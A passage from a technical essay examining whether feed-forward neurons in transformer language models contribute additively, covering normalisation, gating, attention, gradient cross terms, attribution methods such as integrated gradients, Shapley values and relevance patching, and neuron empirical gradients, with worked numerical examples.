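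Only the first arrangement passes on the neurons' sum unchanged. Suppose a layer has two active neurons, which write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and the model divides their sum by its length before adding it to the stream. The sum $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the layer adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. Ablating the second neuron leaves $(3, 0)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ after the division. The first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1, although the second neuron wrote nothing to it and the first neuron's activation did not change. In Gemma 4 or OLMo 2, neurons in the same layer can therefore interact before their output reaches the stream.

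In BERT, layer normalization divides the whole residual stream after every addition, so it also rescales what all earlier layers have added. Dai and colleagues zeroed groups of knowledge neurons in BERT-base, so the outputs of even those in the same layer passed through a shared division immediately afterwards.

### Dividing the stream by its length

In models that normalise only the inputs to each attention or feed-forward part, neurons still affect one another through normalisation, but one step later. The next part divides the stream by its length before using it, and a final normalisation does the same before the model computes the logits.

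In a two-coordinate example, the stream is $(3, 4)$, and a later component divides it by its length and reads the first coordinate. Neuron A adds $(3, 0)$ to the stream and neuron B adds $(0, 26)$.

| Neurons added | Stream | Length | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(3, 4)$ | 5.00 | 0.6000 |
| A | $(6, 4)$ | 7.21 | 0.8321 |
| B | $(3, 30)$ | 30.15 | 0.0995 |
| A and B | $(6, 30)$ | 30.59 | 0.1961 |

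Neuron A raises the reading by 0.232 without B but by only 0.097 with B, so the interaction is −0.135. A writes the same vector in both cases, and B writes nothing in the direction that the component reads. B reduces A's effect by making the stream vector longer, so that A's contribution is a smaller share of it.

B's output in this example is five times as long as the original stream, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose instead that the stream has length 100 and that a neuron adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The length rises to 100.12, and readings in other directions fall by 0.12%. If 400 neurons each add such a vector, all at right angles to one another, the length rises to 141 and those readings fall by 29%. Adding up the 400 single effects would give a fall of 50%, so an interaction that is negligible for a pair of neurons can be large for a group.

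The length of the residual stream also varies between token positions. Baroni and colleagues found that the stream at the first token grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in one of the early layers of GPT-2 Medium. A fixed vector added to the stream after this growth has about a seventh of the influence it would have had before.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found real neurons that resemble B. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had large output weights but barely favoured any token over another. Training penalises large weights, which suggested that these neurons were useful. The 2024 paper found that they write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix, which converts the stream into logits, maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen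 such directions out of 768. Writing in them lengthens the stream, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident but leaves its ranking of the tokens almost the same.

To test this, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it at its original value. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed substantially for six of the suspected neurons. For some of these six, only a small part of the effect remained when the scale was fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, the first-generation Gemma 2B and Llama2-7B.

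One of the six, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, is especially important when text repeats. The researchers showed the model passages of 100 tokens followed by exact copies. On the copies, where the model is normally very confident, they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the original text. The entropy of the prediction, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probabilities, fell by up to 70%. The neuron apparently works as a hedge, raising the loss slightly when the model is right and limiting it when the model is confidently wrong.

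These experiments changed one neuron at a time and did not measure interactions. But if a neuron shrinks all logits by some factor, it also shrinks other neurons' contributions to those logits by about the same factor. The difference between two logits shrinks too, so measuring that difference does not remove the interaction. The result for the 100 random neurons suggests that few single neurons strongly affect the scale, but it does not rule out a strong effect from many neurons together.

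### Models without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues have since removed the division from four sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the scale computed for each token with a fixed average, one normalisation at a time, and trained the model further in between. On filtered text, the final models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best normalised version. On unfiltered text, a few sequences raised the largest model's average loss to 130, apparently because it gave nearly all the probability to wrong tokens in those sequences.

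Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed the normalisations inside the layers during training, in models of up to 30 million parameters, which raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. The final normalisation was harder to remove. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can lower its loss by making its logits larger, so they needed an additional penalty to keep the stream's length stable. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a model of GPT-2's size and raised the loss by only 0.0087, although the further training involved may have hidden part of the increase.

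So small language models can work almost as well without this source of dependence. Ordinary models still have it, and Baroni and colleagues used the modified versions of GPT-2 to estimate its size. They first looked at direct logit attribution, a common method that estimates a component's direct effect on a logit by holding the final normalisation scale at its recorded value. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the estimates differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the average size of those effects. In the version without normalisation, the error was zero because only linear steps remained between the heads' outputs and the logits. We can't assume the 49% figure applies to single neurons, which probably change the stream's length less than a head does.

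Results from the modified models also support the account of confidence neurons. Mean ablation of each of the three strongest confidence neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but not in the version without normalisation. The increase was also much smaller than in the original in a comparison model that kept its normalisation but had the same amount of extra training, so removing normalisation does not account for all of the change.

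Baroni and colleagues then tested whether attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, became more accurate without normalisation. They patched the residual stream itself on 480 prompts in which the model had to choose between names. Removing normalisation brought no improvement, although Neel Nanda had called it a particularly difficult nonlinearity for the method. The researchers concluded that the errors probably came from the model's other nonlinear steps.

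### Activation functions, gates and attention

A later neuron first takes a weighted sum of the coordinates it reads. If the normalisation scale is fixed, earlier neurons' contributions to this sum are additive. The later neuron then applies its activation function to the sum. Suppose that its activation is $\max(0,\, s - 1.5)$, where the sum $s$ starts at 0, and that two earlier neurons each add 1 to $s$. Either one alone leaves the activation at 0, but both together raise it to 0.5. If other neurons have already raised $s$ to 5, each of the two adds 1 to the activation and both together add 2. With this kind of function, the two neurons interact only when one of the changes takes the sum across the threshold.

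GELU and Swish are curved, so additivity is only approximate even above the threshold. Oskin also notes that GELU does not rise everywhere. As its input increases, GELU falls to a minimum at about −0.75 and then rises. Suppose a later neuron's input is −2 and two earlier neurons each add 1 to it. Either one alone lowers the activation by 0.11, but both together raise it by 0.05. The neurons' separate effects can therefore give the wrong direction for their combined effect, although the amounts are small in this part of the curve.

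Gated layers also multiply two factors, a gate and a second factor, to compute each neuron's activation. Suppose both factors of a later neuron are 0. One earlier neuron raises the gate to 3.9, and another raises the second factor to 1. The activation stays at 0 if only one of them acts, but rises to 3.9 if both do. In general, if one neuron changes the gate by $\Delta g$ and another changes the second factor by $\Delta v$, their interaction at this step is $\Delta g \, \Delta v$. This term does not vanish when the later neuron is already active.

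An attention head computes a query vector at each position and compares it with the key vector at every position it can attend to. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors. If the weights are fixed, changes to the values have additive effects. But neurons also affect the weights. When one neuron changes the query and another changes a key, their effects on the score interact multiplicatively. A higher weight on one position also leaves less weight for the others, because the weights sum to one.

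An attention head also multiplies weights by values. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions, with values 1 and 0, its output is 0.5. If neuron A raises the first score by 2, the first weight and the output both rise to 0.88. If neuron B instead raises the first value to 2, the output rises to 1. Together they raise the output to 1.76, which is 0.38 more than it would be if their separate effects simply added.

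Some models have further nonlinear steps. Gemma 4 and OLMo 2 normalise queries and keys before comparing them. Gemma 2 limits the final logits to between −30 and 30 by replacing each logit $\ell$ with $30\tanh(\ell/30)$ (*Gemma 2*, 2024). If two neurons each add 2 to a raw logit of 20, the first to be added raises the final value by 1.27 and the second raises it by another 1.17. Logits in this model are therefore not quite linear even in the normalised stream. Every model ends by converting logits to probabilities, which can make additive effects on logits look like interactions.

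### Neurons in different layers

A neuron can also change the activation of a neuron in a later layer, but not of one in its own layer. At a given token position, about 97% of the pairs of neurons in Llama2-7B are in different layers. In these pairs, the later neuron can mediate the earlier one's effect on the output, though most of these connections may be very weak.

How neurons affect one another depends on the architecture. In most models, the feed-forward part of a layer reads the stream after the same layer's attention has added its output. A neuron in layer 5 can affect layer 6 neurons at later positions as well as its own, because layer 6's attention carries its contribution forward. Oskin explains that in the Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer read the same input and work in parallel. The layer 5 neuron's contribution still reaches later positions through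 layer 6's attention, but it cannot affect neurons there until layer 7. Neurons in the last layer have no later neurons to affect, so their contributions depend on one another only through the steps between that layer and the output. Stolfo and colleagues concentrated on the last layer for this reason.

Oskin shows that mediation between neurons can be strong. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, he engineered a connection that drove an existing neuron from two layers earlier, and 86% of the effect passed through that neuron. This shows that the architecture allows strong mediation, but not that training usually produces it.

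In his measurements of the same model, many thousands of earlier components (feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads) contribute to a neuron's normal input, but most of their contributions cancel. About a dozen components account for 90% of the net input. When contributions are added by size, ignoring sign, it takes roughly a thousand times as many components to reach 90% of the total. A neuron's activation can therefore depend on a small difference between large opposing sums.

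Stolfo and colleagues found a related dependence between attention heads and neuron 2378. Three heads in GPT-2 Small detect that a passage is repeating. The researchers measured the neuron's activation after disabling these heads by forcing their attention onto the first token. Disabling one head lowered the activation considerably, and disabling all three lowered it further, almost to its value before the repetition began. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, so the heads' joint effect on the neuron was larger than their separate effects suggested.

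A logit can still be written as an exact sum over all these components. Oskin multiplies each component's activation by the amount its output vector points towards the token, and divides by the scale of the final stream. The results, plus a share from the initial token vector, add up to the logit. But this sum describes one run of the model. Ablating a neuron removes its term and can also change the final scale and the activations in later layers, which alters the other terms. The effects of ablating several neurons therefore may not add up, even though the decomposition of the output is exact.

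### Superposition

Another reason to study neurons together is the way they may represent features, which are properties of the text such as "this is about Japan". A model may need to represent many more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features.

Four neurons, for example, can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Each neuron is then active for three features, so identifying which one is present requires looking at the other neurons. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the features assigned to pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are both present, all four neurons are active, just as they would be for the features assigned to (1, 3) and (2, 4).

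This claim concerns how to read the neurons and does not imply that they interact. If a later component responds to a feature by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, their effects on it are exactly additive even though neither neuron identifies the feature alone. But if the component should ignore the neurons' other features, it needs a threshold so that one active neuron is not enough to activate it, and this threshold produces an interaction. Two neurons that each represent a single clear feature also interact if one controls a later neuron's gate and the other controls that neuron's second factor. Superposition can lead to interactions, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

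Most researchers have assumed that features are spread over neurons, so they train sparse autoencoders to find other units to analyse. Arora and colleagues question how much this spreading matters in practice. On the verb task mentioned earlier, they also compared neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoder features. With a better scoring method, neurons gave circuits as small as the learned features did, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely. They suggest that the activation function makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, because it acts on each coordinate separately. A small circuit does not rule out superposition, since the same 200 neurons may also take part in unrelated behaviours.

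## What a per-neuron gradient leaves out

A researcher can estimate the effect of changing several neurons together by multiplying each neuron's gradient by its planned change and adding the results. This assumes that the output changes linearly with the neurons' activations, so the estimate misses nonlinear effects, including those where the effect of changing one neuron depends on the activation of another.

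### The cross term

Take two neurons in the same layer, so that neither can change the other, and let $f(x_1, x_2)$ be the output measure when their activations are $x_1$ and $x_2$. If an experimenter shifts the activations by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, a Taylor expansion gives the change in $f$ as

$$\Delta f = g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{11}\delta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{22}\delta_2^2 + H_{12}\,\delta_1\delta_2 + \dots$$

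Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the per-neuron gradients. The second derivative $H_{12}$ is the rate at which neuron 1's gradient changes as neuron 2's activation changes, and the matrix of all second derivatives is the Hessian. The dots stand for higher-order terms, which become negligible for small enough changes in activation.

If only neuron 1 changes, $\delta_2 = 0$ and every term containing $\delta_2$ disappears. Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect therefore leaves only the terms that contain both changes, led by the cross term $H_{12}\,\delta_1\delta_2$. For a smooth function, the interaction exactly equals $\delta_1\delta_2$ times the average of the cross derivative over the rectangle of states between the starting and final activations.

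A per-neuron gradient is the slope with respect to one neuron's activation when earlier neurons and the others in its layer are held fixed at their current values, while later neurons respond as they normally would. Changing another neuron in the same layer as well may change this slope, and the original gradient does not show by how much.

A group of $n$ neurons has $n$ gradients but $n(n-1)/2$ cross terms, so small interactions can add up. Suppose ablating any one of 400 neurons changes the output by −0.001 and every cross term is +0.000002. The effects of any pair are additive to within about 0.1%, but the 79,800 cross terms together contribute +0.16, against a sum of single effects of −0.40. If the cross terms had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total with a magnitude of around 0.0006. The error for a large group therefore depends on both the size of the interactions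 and whether they tend to have the same sign.

Researchers who prune networks faced the same problem with weights. LeCun, Denker and Solla's Optimal Brain Damage (1990) estimates how much deleting a weight would raise the training loss. The gradients of a trained network are close to zero, so the method uses second derivatives, but it keeps only each weight's own second derivative, $H_{ii}$. It therefore assumes that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) keeps the cross terms and uses them to adjust the remaining weights after a deletion.

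Suppose the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, with both weights at 1 after training. Deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 1, so the weights' own terms add up to a rise of 2 for deleting both. The actual rise is 4, and the cross term accounts for the other 2. But if only $w_1$ is deleted and $w_2$ can then adjust, $w_2$ moves to 2 and the loss returns to 0.

### Gradients on the toy models

The earlier toy models show where adding gradients works and where it fails. In the table below, an experimenter changes both neurons from 1 to 0, and drops count as positive.

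| Toy model | Gradients | Drop estimated from gradients | Cross term | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Product | 1 and 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Chain | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the output is the product $x_1x_2$ and both neurons are at 1, the gradient with respect to each neuron is 1. Each gradient correctly gives the drop from setting that neuron alone to 0, but their sum is twice the drop from setting both to 0, because it omits the cross term. If both neurons start at 0 instead, both gradients are 0. Setting both neurons to 1 then raises the output by 1, and this rise comes entirely from the cross term.

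The gradients of $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) are zero because the output is flat there. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same function to illustrate saturation, where a signal has reached its limit and small changes in the inputs no longer affect it. The Hessian is also zero there, so adding second-order terms doesn't help.

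A smooth curve has nonzero second derivatives, but including them may barely improve the estimate. In the earlier S-shaped example, ablating two neurons together lowered the activation of a third by 0.95. The estimate from the gradients alone is a drop of 0.0015, and adding all second-order terms raises it to 0.010, about a hundredth of the true value. The estimate remains too small because a Taylor expansion describes the function near its starting point, and here the steep part of the curve is far from that point.

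Saturation is especially likely when a network is confident. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined this in Inception, an image classifier, by scaling an image's pixels from zero to their normal values. Even the pre-softmax score of the top class levelled off. The paper suggests that the gradients of important features fade only after the network has learned those features well. In a language model, the final softmax alone can have this effect. The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.001 at 0.999. So if "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.999, the gradient of that probability is very small for every neuron that acts through the "Tokyo" logit, including the neurons that made the model confident.

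Summing the per-neuron gradients fails for the chain, where neuron 2 copies neuron 1, even though the chain is linear. Backpropagation carries the slope of 1 through neuron 2 to neuron 1, so the sum counts the same path twice.

Neuron 1's gradient includes the effect of neuron 2 falling with it, but ablating both neurons fixes neuron 2 at 0 whatever neuron 1 does. The sum of the two neurons' estimated effects would be correct if the experimenter subtracted 1 from neuron 2's activation instead of overwriting it. Neuron 2 would then fall from 1 to 0 because of neuron 1, and from 0 to −1 because of the subtraction. Stopping backpropagation at neuron 2 also makes the sum correct for ablation, because it leaves only neuron 1's direct effect, which is zero. However, neuron 1 is then assigned no effect, even though it controls the whole output.

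### Dividing an interaction among neurons

Some methods divide the neurons' joint effect into per-neuron scores that add up to the total. These methods need a rule for splitting any part of the effect that the neurons produce only in combination.

Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual state. For the product, let both neurons rise together from 0 to 1, so that $x_1 = x_2 = t$. The gradient for neuron 1 is $x_2 = t$, and its score is

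$$\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By symmetry, neuron 2 also gets one half, and the scores sum to the output of 1. The method also assigns nonzero scores to saturated neurons. For $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ on the same path, both gradients are 1 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so each neuron again gets one half. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives a related example with a single hidden unit. The gradient at the unit's current activation is zero because the output has stopped rising, but averaging over the earlier part of the path gives the unit full credit.

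The result depends on which neurons move. Dai and colleagues moved one neuron at a time, and Arora and colleagues give a similar formula. Such scores estimate single effects and do not divide any interaction among the neurons, but they take many backward passes to compute. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, which at the same rate would require about 4.6 million passes for a single token position. Moving all components together takes only ten passes, but Zhang and Wang point out that the scores then mix single effects with interactions.

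Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over orders instead of following a path. An experimenter ablates the neurons one after another, records how much each removal lowers the output, and repeats this for every possible order. With two neurons there are two orders, so neuron 1's value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(1) + D(1,2) - D(2)\big] = D(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(1,2).$$

In a pair, each neuron gets its single effect plus half the interaction. In a larger group, the same rule gives each neuron an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Calculating these shares requires knowing the effects of all subgroups.

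For the product, the formula gives $1 - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$ for each neuron. The chain has the same drops and therefore the same scores. In the either-suffices model, the single effects are 0 and the interaction is +1, so each neuron again gets one half. Ablating one neuron removes the whole output in the product and the chain, but changes nothing in the either-suffices model. The scores add up to the total in all three cases, but we can no longer tell from a score of one half what removing that neuron would do.

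Methods whose scores sum to the same total can also divide it differently among neurons. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 3 and 2 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 2 to neuron 2, whose activation is smaller along the whole path. Shapley values give 1 to each neuron, since neither produces any output without the other. Shrikumar and colleagues report that a simple version of their method, DeepLIFT, also gives everything to the smaller input. Two of the three methods therefore give neuron 1 a score of 0, even though ablating it alone reduces the output to 0.

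### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, obtains scores that add up from a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation. On the way back through the network, RelP treats some quantities as constants:

- It fixes the scale that normalisation divides by.
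- It fixes the attention weights, so that only changes to the values count.
- It writes an activation function such as Swish as its input times a factor, and fixes the factor.
- It halves the gradient where two varying quantities multiply, as in a gated layer.

Halving the gradients gives one half to each neuron in the product, the same as integrated gradients and Shapley values. According to Arora and colleagues, halving also keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. This holds when the score is the coefficient times the full activation, which corresponds to a baseline of zero. The total applies to each layer separately, so both neurons in the chain still get a full score of 1.

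The treatment of activation functions makes the sum of the neurons' effects exact but the individual effects inexact. For example, if two neurons each add 0.5 to the input of a later Swish function, its input is 1 and its output is 0.731.

| | One neuron | Sum for both |
|---|---|---|
| True drop when ablated alone | 0.420 | 0.840 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.464 | 0.928 |
| RelP score | 0.366 | 0.731 |

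Ablating both neurons lowers the output by 0.731, exactly the sum of their RelP scores. But the ordinary gradient is closer than the RelP score to the effect of ablating one of them.

Fixing the normalisation scale removes some interactions instead of dividing them among neurons. In the earlier two-coordinate example, neuron B lowered a later component's reading from 0.60 to 0.10 only by making the stream longer. RelP ignores this change in length, so it gives B a score of exactly zero. The ordinary gradient has the right sign but estimates the effect as 0.09 instead of 0.50. The confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found work largely through this scale, so RelP should greatly underestimate their effects. For the same reason, RelP gives a score of zero to a neuron whose only effect is to change which positions an attention head attends to.

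In practice, RelP often does better than the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over all coordinates of each layer's output before comparing, so the result applies to whole layers, not individual neurons. A fixed factor is exact when an activation function's entire input falls to zero, which may help RelP more with large changes than with single neurons.

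For neurons, the main evidence is indirect. Arora and colleagues found smaller circuits when they ranked neurons with RelP than with integrated gradients. This tests whether the selected neurons work as a group, but it does not compare each neuron's score with the effect of changing that neuron. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP only to suggest candidate neurons, then tests them by intervention.

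### Errors for single components

A gradient can misestimate the effect of even a single neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) published an early study of these errors in *AtP*. They looked for components that matter when patched but have very low gradient scores, and identified two common causes.

A gradient can miss large effects when attention is saturated. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change to a query or key barely affects the weights, but replacing that query or key with its counterpart from another prompt may change them a lot. The researchers therefore recomputed the attention softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

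The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in estimating the indirect effect can make the gradient miss most of the total. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later neuron, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

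Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, this would give the neuron above a score of about 0.09, which is still inaccurate but high enough for someone to notice the neuron and patch it. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

Zhang and Wang instead estimate the leading error directly. For a single neuron with gradient $g$ and second derivative $H$, a shift of $\delta$ has the true effect

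$$\Delta = g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}H\delta^2 + \text{remainder}.$$

Attribution patching keeps only $g\,\delta$. To obtain the next term, they differentiate the gradient once more in the direction of the shift. This gives a Hessian-vector product without computing the whole Hessian, at about three times the cost of the gradient alone. They also define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

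$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|H\delta^2|}{2\,|g\,\delta|}.$$

A score close to 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on attention heads and feed-forward units in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

In the main tests, the researchers replaced one token of a factual prompt with a random token and measured how patching changed the log-probability of the right answer. The table shows the median relative errors before and after the correction.

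| Patched component | Model | Gradient | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Neuron's input, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron's input, before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
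| Whole feed-forward output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

For neurons in the sense used here, the gradient is therefore usually a good estimate of the single effect, and the correction adds almost nothing. Zhang and Wang themselves recommend ordinary attribution patching in this case. The gradient estimate can still be badly wrong for particular components. In a task with two names, one attention head in GPT-2 Small ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was less than a quarter of the true value. The correction moved it up to 12th.

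The correction also assumes the change is not too large. For attention heads in Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. This is plausible for attention heads and whole layers, but much of the error for neuron inputs seems to come from the neuron's own activation function. In Pythia, only that function separates a neuron's input from its activation, and patching the activation instead of the input cuts the median error from 35% to between 4% and 6%.

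Their argument against this explanation has a gap. If $\phi$ is the activation function, $z$ its input, $a = \phi(z)$ the neuron's activation and $M(a)$ the output measure, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''(a)\,\phi'(z)^2 + M'(a)\,\phi''(z).$$

The first term comes from curvature later in the network and the second from the activation function. Zhang and Wang report that a local correction of $\frac{1}{2}\phi''(z)\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%. But this formula omits the factor $M'(a)$, which determines the size and sign of the neuron's influence on the output, so these errors are weak evidence about the second term.

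### From accurate single effects to joint effects

A gradient can accurately estimate the effect of ablating each neuron separately and still give the wrong effect for ablating them together. The product $x_1 x_2$ is linear in each neuron when the other is fixed, so each neuron's own second derivative is zero and each gets a perfect reliability score of 0. However, the gradient estimate for ablating both is twice the true drop. Errors of 4% to 6% for single neurons therefore do not show that neurons contribute additively.

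The whole-layer results give some indirect evidence about the missing cross terms. Patching a layer's entire output changes all its neurons at once, so the second-order term includes the cross term for every pair of neurons in the layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gradient had a median error of 46% for these patches, and adding the second-order term reduced it to 16%. Pairwise interactions that are negligible for most individual neurons may therefore be large in total. The comparison is imperfect because the single-neuron results come from Pythia. A whole layer's relative error can also be high just because its neurons' effects on the output partly cancel, leaving a small total effect.

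Zhang and Wang leave the cross terms out of their formal results because they want to rank components by their individual effects. They estimate that measuring all the cross terms would take a number of Hessian-vector products proportional to the square of the number of components. Neurons would need fewer because each activation is a single number, so one product, computed for a shift in one neuron, gives that neuron's cross terms with all the others. A model with 352,256 neurons would therefore need 352,256 products per token position. For one chosen group of neurons, a single product for the joint shift gives the group's entire second-order term.

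This would be a first test of additivity that takes little compute, although saturation could hide large interactions, as in the either-suffices model. For neurons in different layers, the result would also describe shifts added to the activations, not ablations that overwrite them, as in the chain. Zhang and Wang do not report such a test for groups of neurons, but an appendix does describe obtaining the corrections for all components from one joint product. Algebraically, each neuron's correction would then include half of its cross terms with all the others, so it would divide interactions as Shapley values do instead of estimating a single effect.

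A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the components they had not patched. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error for feed-forward neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

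Errors with the same sign help this kind of correction, but they accumulate instead of cancelling when someone adds up uncorrected estimates over a large group of neurons. This happens even if the neurons' true effects are additive. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate estimates of isolated effects do not guarantee that a circuit will behave as expected when someone intervenes on its components together.

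## The neuron empirical gradient and its test on many neurons at once

A backpropagated gradient gives the slope of the output at a single point. Zhao and colleagues instead shifted the activations of individual feed-forward neurons through a range of values, recorded the output each time and fitted a straight line to each neuron's results. They called the slope of this line the neuron empirical gradient (NEG). They also changed up to 4,096 neurons together and compared the effect on the output with the sum of the neurons' slopes. This comparison provides direct evidence about additivity, although a good result would not prove that the neurons are additive.

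### Measuring the slope

The prompts come from MyriadLAMA, a dataset that contains many wordings of each factual question. For each model, Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. BERT models filled in a blank, and the other models followed an instruction to answer with one token. For the output, they measured the probability of the correct answer.

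The researchers shifted one neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2, a range that covers most activations in these models. Each combination of neuron, prompt and answer takes 100 runs, so measuring every neuron of Llama2-7B would take about 35 million runs for one prompt. They therefore measured only some neurons, chosen either at random or for their large backpropagated gradients.

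If a shift of $\delta_j$ changes the probability by $\Delta P_j$, the best-fitting line through the origin has the slope

$$\mathrm{NEG} = \frac{\sum_j \delta_j\,\Delta P_j}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

The line passes through the origin because a shift of zero doesn't change the probability. For example, if shifts of −2, −1, 1 and 2 change the probability by −0.03, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, the NEG is $0.20/10 = 0.02$ per unit of activation.

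Quadratic curvature does not affect this slope, because the shifts are symmetric around zero. If the curve is $\Delta P = g\delta + c\delta^2$, the terms with $c$ cancel between each positive shift and its negative counterpart, and the NEG equals $g$, the ordinary gradient. The NEG and the gradient differ if the curve has a more complicated shape, such as one that levels off in both directions.

### How straight the lines are

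Zhao and colleagues measured how well a line fits by the absolute Pearson correlation between the shifts and the resulting probabilities. For neurons with large gradients, the average correlation was above 0.95 within a range of ±2 and declined as the range widened. They therefore restricted later measurements to ±2 and called a neuron linear if its correlation there was at least 0.95. Between 91% and 98% of the neurons they tested were linear in three BERT models and three Llama2 models, but only 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B.

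A correlation of 0.95 still allows considerable curvature. Suppose that shifting a neuron up by 2 raises the probability by 0.04, that shifting it down by 2 lowers the probability by 0.01, and that a quadratic curve connects these points. The upward shift has four times the effect of the downward shift, but the correlation is just over 0.95, so the neuron counts as linear. Its NEG of 0.0125 predicts a change of 0.025 in either direction.

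The exact shares are also uncertain, because different versions of the work disagree. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024), a technical report, gives the share of linear neurons in BERT-large as 92.2% at a threshold of 0.99. A Japanese version by the same researchers, *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合* (趙, 江 and 吉永, 2025), reports 87.6% for the same model at the looser threshold of 0.95. Both versions describe the neurons as randomly chosen. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce the share in the same data, so the two figures must come from different measurements, or one is wrong. An appendix to the English paper repeats the 87.6% but attributes it to the neurons with the largest gradients.

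The figures depend on which neurons are chosen. Random neurons in the Llama2 models had a lower average correlation, and it rose as the shifts became larger, whereas a smooth curve should look straightest over a short range. Zhao and colleagues suggest that numerical noise hides the very small effects of most neurons in these models. In their technical report, the absolute gradients of all neurons add up to 129.70 in BERT-base and only 0.36 in Llama2-7B, which has almost ten times as many neurons. That averages about 0.0035 per neuron in BERT-base and about a millionth in Llama2-7B. A shift of 2 would therefore typically change the probability by 0.007 in BERT-base and 0.000002 in Llama2-7B.

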